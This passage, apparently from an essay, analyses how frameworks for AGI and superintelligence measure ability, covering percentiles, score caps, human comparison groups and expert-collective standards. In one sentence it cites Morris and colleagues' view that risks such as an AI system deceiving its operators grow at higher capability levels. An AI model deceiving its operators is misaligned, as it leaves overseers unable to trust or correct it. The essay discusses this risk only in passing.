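Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that all this is irrelevant because they set out to define human-level AI. Their definition excludes what they call a "superhuman aggregate" of the combined knowledge and skills of educated people. They define superintelligence separately, as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

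The framework also defines several dangerous or disruptive kinds of AI separately from AGI, and any of them could come before or after it. One is a system that could engineer a pandemic pathogen, and another is a system that could carry out all of AI research and development without human help. A system could meet either definition whatever its AGI Score, so a government that used the framework as intended wouldn't treat 57% as a sign that GPT-5's successors were harmless.

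They also recommend reporting the score for each ability alongside the total, because a system that scored 90% overall could still score 0% for memory storage and have a kind of amnesia.

This is a good defence of the definition. Finding out whether machines have caught up with people in every major area requires a list of areas and a pass mark for each, and extra credit for superhuman mathematics would only obscure the answer. The ten scores also show what is missing, which a single "yes" or "no" would not.

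This defence is less convincing when the score is used to measure progress, as Hendrycks and colleagues also use it. They write that the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 quantify "rapid progress" as well as the remaining gap. The totals do measure the gap, but they measure progress only in areas where a model is still behind people. Reporting the profile of domain scores doesn't fix this, because each domain has its own cap. GPT-5 and a model that proves famous conjectures would both score 10 out of 10 for mathematics.

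The separate definition of superintelligence does not measure ability above 100% either, because it has no scale and does not put a number on "greatly exceeds". A system that scored 100% and then doubled its abilities every year would stay at 100% until somebody judged that it had become superintelligent.

A small improvement would be to publish the raw results next to the points. Graders already have to measure error rates, reaction times and percentiles to decide whether a model passes. A drop in the error rate from 5% to 1% shows progress even when the points don't change. Raw results would help less in mathematics, where harder questions are needed to measure progress once a model answers every question correctly.

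### Do the tests measure the same thing in machines?

A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human cognitive abilities are correlated. Someone who does well on pattern puzzles will probably do well on many other cognitive tests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI abilities may not be correlated in this way. They give reasoning the same 10 points as every other domain because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. The same uncertainty applies to Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties, which also draws on research into human cognition.

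The difficulty comes from factor analysis, which uses differences among people, all of whom have human brains. The same calculation applied to machines could produce a different set of factors.

Researchers have tried to study this, but the data are poor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) assembles the scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of late 2025. Only 19 of the models have results on all five core benchmarks. Early models have no scores on tests that didn't exist yet, and companies no longer routinely report newer models' scores on older tests. Saturated tests also leave hardly any differences between models to analyse.

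The models are also an unusual sample. OpenAI and Anthropic made 21 of the 39, and many of those are successive versions of one product. Newer models generally use more computing power and better methods, which improves many abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, that found strong correlations between AI systems' capabilities and the computing power used to train them. So if newer models are better at both law and geometry, that doesn't show that the two depend on a common ability. Similarly, in a group of children aged 4 to 14, the taller ones know more words, but only because they are older.

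A machine can also pass a test by training on more similar problems than most people could. Pattern puzzles are supposed to measure reasoning about something new. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model's written reasoning matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta, which is the benchmark's own colour code and was not mentioned in the prompt. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the training data included plenty of ARC material. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on so many similar puzzles that the private test puzzles were no longer very new to them.

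A machine's score also depends on the software around it. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with software that researchers had built around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the software. It is unclear which of these scores reflects the model's ability. Better instructions can also raise a person's score, but rarely from 0% to nearly 100%.

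A few tests have no close human equivalent. Three of the visual processing points are for generating pictures and short videos. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a computer produces an image directly, whereas a person imagines a simple image and usually needs tools to show anyone a complicated one.

The battery is still useful because its tests are good evidence about the particular things they test. A model that can describe last week's conversation, for example, has remembered it, whatever the mechanism. But the tests are much weaker evidence about anything else, so a score of 100% would not guarantee that a machine could do everything an educated adult can. And if the important abilities of future machines don't fit the ten headings, the score won't measure them, even if the cap is removed.

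### Thompson's countdown to AGI

A popular percentage on the web has a similar problem at the top of its scale and lacks the careful test design. Alan Thompson, an AI consultant who previously worked with gifted children, publishes *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a running estimate of how close machines are to AGI. It stood at 94% in July 2025 and 98% in July 2026.

Thompson's standard for AGI is unclear because he defines it as a machine that performs at the level of a median human, but on the same page describes one that understands the world at least as well as any human in practically every field. He gives reasons for each update to his percentage but no formula, so the figure is his own judgement.

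Thompson requires AGI to have a body, and the remaining milestones include assembling IKEA furniture, so most of the recent increases came from robotics. The countdown's rise to 98% followed Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid robot but screwed in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts. The countdown didn't move when xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, even though the model had a perfect score on a difficult mathematics competition. Thompson explained that further increases would require AI to have more of an average person's abilities.

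He now keeps a second list, for superintelligence. According to a 2026 note, he updates it more often than the countdown because AI systems keep making new discoveries. Such discoveries cannot advance the countdown, because its 2 remaining points are both reserved for ordinary human abilities.

### Efficiency scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3's scores also stop at human parity, even though a machine can finish a game in fewer actions than a person. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a system for playing the games, gives the official scorer's formula for a single level:

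$$S = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $h$ and $a$ are the numbers of actions taken by the median human and the AI. An AI reaches the limit of 1.15 by using about 7% fewer actions than the median human. (*ARC-AGI-3* prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow 1.32, but its text gives 115% as the maximum for a level.)

The limit of 100% on each game can then cancel the bonus. In a game of five levels with weights of 1 to 5, suppose an AI matches the median human on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2, and earns the maximum on the last three. The weighted average is

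$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 12 \times 1.15}{15} = 1.02$$

and the scorer records 100%, the same as for an AI that only matched the median human throughout.

On the standard software, the best score was still below 100% in late 2026. *Tycho* (2026) reports that it rose from 1.52% among models released up to June to 81.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2, by 22 November. With specialised software, two systems have already reached 100% on the 25 public games. The Tycho system did so in July with Claude Opus 5, using 6,641 actions at a cost of about $2,990. A later entry with GPT-6.1 Sol used 6,781 actions. Its developers put the cost at $158, although this estimate is based on a partial record and the system found its routes over repeated attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation warns against treating scores on the public games as progress towards AGI, since a program that only replays human moves also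 gets 100%.

*VISTA* reports the total number of actions alongside the score, to separate runs that would otherwise tie. This is a simple way around both caps, but efficiency is still limited because every level has a shortest possible solution. If the median human needs 50 actions and the shortest route takes 20, no player, however intelligent, can be more than 2.5 times as efficient as the median human. Removing the caps from the formula would show how far machines are ahead of people on these games, but only up to perfect play.

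## Percentile levels and the single superhuman tier

Using 10% fewer moves than the median player might be an ordinary result in one puzzle game and a very rare one in another. Percentiles are easier to compare across games because a percentile is always the share of some group of people that a system outperforms. Google DeepMind has based two frameworks for measuring progress towards AGI on percentiles. Both are informative until a system outperforms everyone in the group, because it can't rank any higher after that.

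### Levels of AGI

The first framework comes from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), which also surveys nine earlier definitions of AGI. The paper first appeared in 2023 and was revised in September 2025. The framework rates a system's performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do at that standard.

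| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | calculator software | people doing small online tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
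| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, which for writing in English means adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues originally called Level 4 "Virtuoso" and now call it "Exceptional", with the same threshold. Their examples date from 2023, and the revised table still has no general system above Level 1.

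A general system's level depends on its weaker abilities. To reach Level 2, it has to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and superhuman ability at a few others doesn't make up for failures. In a follow-up paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe the level as a floor with spikes of higher ability above it. (This is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, not OpenAI's chief executive.)

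Models still make mistakes on some easy tasks. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 simple prompts that test whether models can answer everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). One task is to count the blocks on a table. Each question comes with three variations in the wording, objects or layout. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right 92.4% of the time (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Whether that is worse than the median adult depends on how often people get the same questions wrong.

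Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and how many of them a system must master. They ask for "most" tasks in one place, but elsewhere they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. A system that beat every human at 60% of tasks would be a superintelligence under the first wording but not the second. They want testers to keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do.

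Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the framework for allowing only two degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes their alternative, which has five steps, from mastery of a single task, such as one game, to the whole range of human cognitive tasks. This scale better describes systems that are neither narrow nor fully general, but it stops at the human range.

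### What Level 5 puts together

Level 5 starts just above the best human and has no upper limit. It includes both a system that proves theorems slightly faster than the best living mathematician and one that completes a century's worth of mathematics in an afternoon.

The narrow systems at Level 5 already differ a good deal. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, and Morris and colleagues judge that it does this better than the world's top scientists. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, another chess program, in a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. Stockfish has improved a lot since then. Both programs are still at Level 5, although chess ratings can measure such differences.

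Deep Blue and AlphaGo are one level lower even though each defeated one of the world's strongest human players, presumably because each also lost a game in the match. A calculator does long division better than any human, but Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because it isn't AI.

Level 5 also includes skills that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals. A program that recognised a single monkey alarm call might get the same rating for communicating with animals as one that could converse with a whale.

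For general systems, this whole range has one name, artificial superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* sets a higher bar for the term, the performance of large groups of experts, but it doesn't divide the range above that bar either.

### Why ranks run out

Suppose a system takes the same test as 1,000 randomly chosen people and beats them all. It has outperformed 100% of the sample, but this doesn't show that it would outperform 100% of humans. If a share $p$ of the population could beat the system, the chance that a random sample of $n$ people includes none of them is

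$$(1-p)^n$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, this chance drops below 5% once $p$ is above about 0.3%, so the testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of people would beat the system. In a population of 8 billion, that could still be almost 24 million people. For other sample sizes, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of people tested.

Testing everyone alive would remove the uncertainty but wouldn't add any ranks. If an ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), we can convert each rank into a number of standard deviations above the mean. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the mean. First place among 8 billion people is about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean. On the IQ scale, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that is a score near 195.

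The next table applies both calculations to the levels, treating the whole population as the reference group for simplicity. The last column gives the number of randomly chosen people a system would have to beat, with no losses, before testers could be 95% confident that it had reached the level.

| Level | Standard deviations above the mean | Equivalent IQ | People to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0 | 100 | 5 |
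| Expert | 1.3 | 119 | 29 |
| Exceptional | 2.3 | 135 | 299 |
| Superhuman | above 6.3 | above 195 | 7.6 billion |

The last figure is so large because a single person might be able to beat the system. A random sample has a 95% chance of including that person only if it includes 95% of humanity. In chess, testers can avoid this problem by inviting the world champion. That is harder for an ability such as noticing one's own mistakes, because there are no championships to identify the best person.

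The table also shows that the levels are uneven in size. "Exceptional" covers about 60 IQ points, three times as many as "Competent", and "Superhuman" covers everything above "Exceptional".

IQ scores can't extend percentile levels beyond the human range, because an IQ is also a rank. Psychologists convert raw test scores into IQs so that the population's results fit a normal curve. A score of 250 is 10 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one person in 10²³ should reach it, which is far more people than have ever lived. The top of the scale also depends on the size of the population. If there were ten times as many people, first place would correspond to an IQ of about 200 rather than 195, so somebody who stayed in first place would gain 5 points without getting any cleverer.

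Very high scores are unreliable for humans too, because test makers have so few people to compare at that level. This is why Guinness dropped its "highest IQ" record in 1990.

### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

Google DeepMind's second framework, by Burnell and colleagues, gives a system a profile instead of a single level. The profile covers ten mental faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception;
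- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic faculties at once.

For each faculty, testers would use a wide range of private tasks and rank the system against the sample of adults with an upper secondary education, who would get the same instructions and tools.

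Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary systems, because many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. They announced the framework in March 2026, along with a competition offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

One of the hypothetical systems is above the human median on all ten faculties. Even if it were only slightly above the median on each, it would have fewer weaknesses than most people. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 would be.

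Another system reaches the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say it could match almost anyone in the sample, but the result would need further scrutiny because no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability. They also consider a stricter test, in which the system must do at least as well as the best person in the sample on every faculty, but object that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

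The best score in a sample varies more than the median or the 99th percentile because it depends on one person. Suppose many teams each test 1,000 people on an ability that follows a normal curve, and express the results on the IQ scale. In 95% of the samples, the median falls within a range of about 2 points, the 99th percentile within about 7, and the best score within about 20, from 140 to 161. The best score also tends to rise with the size of the sample, from an average of 149 with 1,000 people to 158 with 10,000, so a company could make the human maximum easier for its model to beat by testing fewer people.

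### Skilled adults or all adults

The same system can get very different percentiles under the two frameworks. Suppose that 2% of adults can program (an invented figure) and that they all score higher on a programming test than anyone who can't. A system at the 50th percentile of programmers also outperforms the 98% of adults who can't program, which puts it at the 99th percentile of all adults.

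| Programmers outperformed | Level of performance | All adults outperformed | People in a general sample of 1,000 who still beat the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Competent | 99% | 10 |
| 90% | Expert | 99.8% | 2 |
| 99% | Exceptional | 99.98% | 0.2 on average |

For a rare skill such as programming, three of the levels fit into the top 1% of a general sample. A sample of 1,000 adults would include about 20 programmers, too few to distinguish an Expert system from an Exceptional one with any confidence. A general sample therefore stops distinguishing between systems at a much lower level of skill than a sample of skilled people does.

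The better comparison group depends on the ability. A general sample suits many of the ten faculties, since nearly all adults can recognise an angry face or remember a conversation, and excluding those who do these things badly would misrepresent normal performance. Morris, Altman and colleagues note that data on average adults may be easier to find, but that experts can be a more useful comparison for skills with economic or safety implications. For example, judging whether a model makes cyberattacks more dangerous requires comparing it with people who can write software, because most adults pose no such threat.

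The choice of comparison group also affects the popular argument that AGI has arrived because models are better than the average person at writing, coding and analysis. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* classes this view with other performance-based definitions. The average person can't code at all. Even "skilled adults" is loose, because a system will reach a higher percentile among everyone who once took a programming course than among professionals alone.

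### What percentiles are good for

Percentiles have two advantages below the top level. They convert measurements with different units, such as error rates, reaction times and essay marks, into ranks among the same people. They are also easy to understand, so a minister who knows nothing about benchmarks can grasp that a system writes contracts better than 90% of lawyers.

Percentiles are less suitable for averaging. On a normal curve, moving from the 98th to the 99th percentile takes about eleven times as much improvement as moving from the 50th to the 51st. An average of percentiles counts both steps equally, so it understates progress near the top even before a system reaches the highest percentile.

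Morris and colleagues also use the levels to discuss risk. They expect Expert AGI to disrupt the economy as more industries replace workers with machines, but also to make fewer of the dangerous mistakes that weaker systems make. They think many concerns about extreme risks, including a system that deceives its operators, are most likely to become relevant at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. Governments could use the levels to prepare for the different problems at each one.

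This is a good argument for having several levels below human parity, but also for having more above it, where the risks are greatest. A system slightly better than the best human hacker might call for better-protected networks, while one that could break into any network within minutes might need to be kept off the internet. Both would be Level 5 in hacking. Morris and colleagues also propose a separate scale of autonomy, but it doesn't help here, because they expect its last step, a fully autonomous agent, to become possible at around Level 4 or 5.

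### Dividing the top level

The simplest way to divide Level 5 is by breadth. Testers could measure the share of tasks on which a system outperforms every human and set separate grades at 50%, 90% and 100%. This needs no new unit, and it would distinguish a system that is superhuman only in mathematics and programming from one that is superhuman at nearly everything. However, the share can't go above 100%, and it doesn't measure how much better than people the system is.

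Testers could also rank machines against one another, grading system B above system A if B beats A at most tasks. But the ranking wouldn't show how much better B is. The grades would also be unstable, because a system's rank would fall whenever a stronger one arrived.

To measure distance, we need a unit. Morris, Altman and colleagues use the human standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

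Here $x$ is the system's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, the human mean was 6.24 and the standard deviation was 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, or 1.99 standard deviations above the mean, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25, or 2.29 above. In principle, $z$ can keep rising after a system has outscored every human.

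In their worked example, Morris, Altman and colleagues cap the score at 3 standard deviations above the mean to stop extreme results from dominating a profile. They call this a "somewhat arbitrary ceiling" and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of humans, which would bring back the limit of a percentile rank. The limit is even lower on AIME, where a perfect score of 15 is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a higher value would require harder questions.

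The size of a standard deviation depends on how much people differ from one another. Suppose adults read 250 words a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A machine that reads 5,250 words a minute is 100 standard deviations above the mean. If people were more alike and the standard deviation were 25, the same machine would be 200 above it. Like the ratio to a human result, $z$ is undefined on tasks that nobody can do. Human standard deviations are a reasonable unit for comparing a machine with people, but a strange one for comparing two machines that are both far ahead of people.

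*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which borrows its name from an astronomer's scale for civilisations, defines superintelligence by a margin over groups of human experts. For each family of tasks, the margin is

$$m = \frac{\text{average advantage over the experts}}{\text{standard deviation of the advantage} \,/\, \sqrt{\text{number of tasks}}}$$

For example, a system could pass in a family if its margin $m$ is at least 2. The margin mostly shows how sure we can be that the system is ahead, rather than how far ahead it is. Suppose the advantage averages 1 point, with a standard deviation of 10 points between tasks. The margin is 1 with 100 tasks, 2 with 400 tasks and 10 with 10,000. A system with an average advantage of 10 points would also get a margin of 10 if the testers used only 100 tasks. The margin could still rank systems on a fixed set of tasks, but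 the next step counts the share of families in which a system passes, so the result again has a maximum of 100%.

Statisticians can also estimate ability from the difficulty of the questions a system answers correctly. Burnell and colleagues mention this method, known as item response theory, as a possible way to calculate scores before converting them to percentiles. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the system's ability and the question's difficulty, both measured on the same scale:

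$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is 2 units higher. The scale has no maximum, and a machine's position on it need not match any human's.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports related estimates, on a logarithmic scale, for eight groups of abilities. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates of the systems tested. The systems' strongest abilities included factual knowledge, language and social cognition, while their weakest included planning and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight).

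Such a scale could divide Level 5, but only while testers can still find questions that at least one of the systems gets wrong.

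## Choosing the human yardstick, from one adult to large groups of experts

When a test becomes too easy, testers can write harder questions or compare the system with stronger humans. Beating a national laboratory with ten years and a large budget at chemistry is far harder than beating a typical adult, so some researchers define the levels beyond AGI by larger and better-equipped groups of people. This greatly raises the cap on what a definition can measure but doesn't usually remove it, and nobody can test the highest of these standards directly.

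### One system, five comparisons

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that AI companies' definitions don't specify which humans AI should be compared with. Google's, for example, is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". "Humans" could mean the best human at each task, a randomly chosen one, or an average of all humanity.

Suppose an AI solves 70 of 100 programming problems. The table gives invented results for five possible comparisons.

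| Humans in the comparison | Problems they solve | Does the AI outperform them? |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 0 | yes |
| Median programmer without tools | 45 | yes |
| Median programmer with a search engine and testing software | 75 | no |
| Best programmer in the world, without tools | 85 | no |
| Company of 50 programmers, with a month to work | 98 | no |

An AI's makers could claim human-level programming and a critic could deny it, and both could be reporting results accurately if they used different human yardsticks. A stronger human yardstick doesn't make up for testing only a few tasks. Fletcher and Khan note that Google's search engine has recalled more facts than any single person for at least a decade, and nobody calls it AGI.

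### Why the human standard moves

The median programmer in the table goes from 45 problems to 75 just by using ordinary tools, and tools keep improving. *From AGI to ASI*, by Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, notes that education and textbooks also make people more capable. An AI that outperforms the accountants of 1990 might not outperform those of 2026, even if accountants have become no cleverer.

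Genewein and colleagues observe that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. A simpler version of this problem arises whenever people can use the system under test. A programmer who can copy the AI's answers never has to do worse than the AI, so no system, however intelligent, could outperform people under that rule. Any definition that compares machines with people therefore has to limit the people's tools, usually to those available by a set date.

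### Longer tasks and more people

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) replaces the single AGI threshold with a scale of time. Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. His examples run from one second to one year:

- **One second:** recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
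- **One minute:** answering questions about a short text or looking up a fact.
- **One hour:** sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient or giving a legal opinion.
- **One day:** developing an app or reviewing a scientific paper.
- **One month:** founding a company or making a new scientific discovery.
- **One year:** basically everything.

Some projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, take people much longer than a year, but Ngo thinks people can almost always break them into shorter pieces.

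The time limit applies only to the humans. A system that needed a week for a one-hour task could still qualify, although Ngo expects that a system that can do a task at all can nearly always do it with a tiny share of the world's computing power. He compares systems with experts because most people have little experience of most tasks. He thinks beating "most humans" at chess or programming is neither well defined nor very relevant.

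One commenter objected that experts bring years of earlier learning to even the shortest task. The physicist Ed Witten can answer some questions about string theory in a second because he has spent decades building his intuitions. Ngo replied that it would be unfair to pick questions that one expert has already studied, and that a month of new research counts as a one-month task in his framework anyway. This answer works well for Witten's unpublished ideas, but less well for ordinary expertise. A radiologist might read a scan in ten seconds after ten years of training, while a day of data entry needs hardly any training. t is how long a task takes someone who already knows how to do it, which can be very different from how hard the task is to learn.

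Ngo describes performance beyond human level by adding a number of people to the comparison. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

The number of experts and the hours they work don't combine into a single ranking. A hundred experts working for one hour and one expert working for a hundred hours both put in a hundred hours of work, but a system could beat either and lose to the other. If the hundred experts came from a hundred different fields, they could answer hard questions about all of them, but none could learn a new branch of mathematics in an hour. The single expert might learn the mathematics but couldn't master a hundred fields.

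Ngo's scale also has a top, because there are only about 8 billion people to compare a system with. He thinks a one-year AGI would already do nearly everything better than most experts. A system that narrowly beat all of humanity at a year's work would get the same label as one that did so in an afternoon.

### When a larger group does better

Extra people help with some tasks much more than others. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects experiments that compared groups with individuals. In a 1932 study, Shaw found that groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did, partly because members rejected one another's wrong suggestions. In 1952, Taylor and Faust found that groups also did better than individuals at "twenty questions", but groups of four did no better than pairs. Gordon found in 1924 that when people estimated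 an object's weight, the average of a larger group was more accurate.

These were small groups with short tasks, so they are weak evidence about thousands of scientists, but a simple calculation gives an idea of how much the task matters. If each person has an independent chance $q$ of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of $n$ people solves it is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A group of 10,000 people is almost certain to succeed when $q$ is 1 in 1,000, but has only a 0.01% chance when $q$ is 1 in 100 million. If the solution needs an idea that only one living person would have, enlarging the group hardly helps unless it adds that person.

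Genewein and colleagues define a collective's performance generously, as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. This sensibly prevents a crowd from setting a lower standard than one genius, but testers would need to know who the genius is and how large the ideal team would be.

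Real organisations are easier to outperform than these imaginary ones. A commenter on AI Impacts' article points out that companies can make mistakes for years that outsiders recognise, and that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive. An AI that outperformed a real company of 20,000 people might still achieve far less than the same people could with perfect coordination.

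### Ten years with 2010 technology

Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median person. For superintelligence, they require at least a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The system should also be about ten times faster or more, finishing the ten-year project within a year. They acknowledge that a system with only expert-level ability across a broad range of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

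The date is meant to stop the experts from building a superintelligence and letting it do the work. Ten years from 2010 probably wouldn't be enough to build one. Real AI researchers started with 2010's technology, and by 2020 they had produced GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent text but was nowhere near superintelligent.

However, the 2010 cutoff also gives the AI an advantage unrelated to intelligence. Biologists developed CRISPR gene editing in 2012, so the experts would have to design a gene therapy without it unless they invented it themselves. An AI might beat them only because it had read later papers. To measure ability alone, testers would have to remove everything after 2010 from the AI's training data.

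Nobody is going to run this comparison. Paying 20,000 experts $100,000 a year each for ten years would cost $20 billion for a single problem, and the definition covers virtually all tasks. The result would not be available until the ten years were over, and the experts would have to work without using anything they had learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues call the groups hypothetical and their definitions informal, which is adequate for discussing how AI might develop. But anyone claiming that a particular system met the definition would have to guess what the experts could have done.

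Famous open problems offer some evidence without the expense. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for decades before OpenAI's model produced its solution in 2026, so on that problem AI did something that a whole research field had not. This still falls far short of passing the test, because far fewer than 20,000 experts had coordinated their work on the problem, and one success in mathematics doesn't show that the model would outperform such a group at drug development or diplomacy. Open problems are also a biased sample because they include only problems that people have failed to solve.

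### When adding people no longer helps

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which doesn't depend on a date. Under it, a system would be superintelligent once it did virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of humans.

Suppose an AI solves 80 of 100 research problems alone and 92 with help from experts. The experts add 12 solutions, so people are not yet obsolete. If the AI's successor solves 97 with or without the experts, they add nothing. Both sides of the comparison include the AI, so the experts can use the latest technology without invalidating the comparison.

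Genewein and colleagues reject this definition for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar than the ten-year comparison, possibly a much higher one, because people with powerful AI tools might keep contributing long after AI had overtaken any group of unaided experts. Second, they think it encourages the common mistake of assuming that such a system would make humans obsolete. They argue that humans would be "far from" obsolete because, even if people could add no useful thinking, they would still be needed to use the system to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

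The worry about obsolescence is mostly a problem with the name. The high threshold is a better objection, because Genewein and colleagues want to describe the path from AGI to superintelligence, and this definition could leave most of that path below the threshold. But this definition would be much more practical to test than the ten-year comparison. Researchers could hire experts and randomly assign problems either to the AI alone or to the AI with the experts.

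These tests would need hard problems, because nobody can improve on a calculator's long division, and a calculator would pass any test that contained only long division. Once people add nothing, a much better AI would also get the same result as one that had only just passed.

### The gap between people as a unit

Another approach still compares the machine with individuals but measures how far ahead of them it is. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a set of forecasts of AI progress, defines two milestones for general ability. One is a top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. It must be able to do any 10% of these jobs at once, rather than all of them, with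 half of the country's AI computing power. This rules out a system that needs too much computing power to be used widely.

Superintelligence is further ahead. On virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between the AI and the best human has to be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional:

$$s_{\text{AI}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

Each $s$ is a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the median. A superintelligence is therefore three times as far above the median as the best human.

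AI Futures Project defines the "median professional" as a hypothetical person, the one who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, had trained for the job. Without this adjustment, the standard would depend on how selective each profession is. Brain surgeons have passed many stages of selection, so the median surgeon may be quite close to the best one, and a small lead over the best surgeon would then count as superintelligence.

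Suppose that a million people take the exam and train for a job, and that the best of them is also the best in the world. First place among a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, so a superintelligence would have to be about 14.3 above it. Only about one person in 5 × 10⁴⁵ would be that good. AI Futures Project suggests imagining samples from parallel Earths, and finding one such person would take about 5 × 10³⁹ of those samples.

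No data exist that far from the median, so testers would have to assume how ability translates into results. The next table gives three invented jobs in which the median trained person produces 100 units. The "equal steps" column assumes that output follows a normal curve. The "equal ratios" column assumes that the logarithm of output does, so each standard deviation multiplies output by the same factor.

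| Job | Best human | Superintelligence, equal steps | Superintelligence, equal ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 120 | 160 | 173 |
| Fixing software | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Mathematical research | 1,000 | 2,800 | 100,000 |

A system could become superintelligent at invoices by checking 33% more of them than the best human, while in mathematics it would need at least 2.8 times the best human's output, and perhaps 100 times. The choice of curve makes little difference for invoices but a large one for mathematics, where a normal curve is implausible because it would give about 30% of people a negative output. The same multiple of the human gap therefore represents different degrees of superiority, depending on how much people differ at each job.

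AI Futures Project uses the same formula to define a superintelligent AI researcher, comparing the AI with the staff of one AI company. The best of 100 researchers would typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above the median, and the best of 1,000 about 3.1. The AI would need to be about 7 standard deviations above the median at a company with 100 researchers, and about 9.3 at one with 1,000. A company could therefore raise the standard for its own AI by hiring more researchers.

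The formula's one advantage over the other definitions is that its multiple can go above 2. An AI could have a lead of 5 or 50 human gaps. AI Futures Project uses the formula only as a threshold, but it could also serve as an open-ended scale if anyone found a reliable way to convert a machine's results into human standard deviations.

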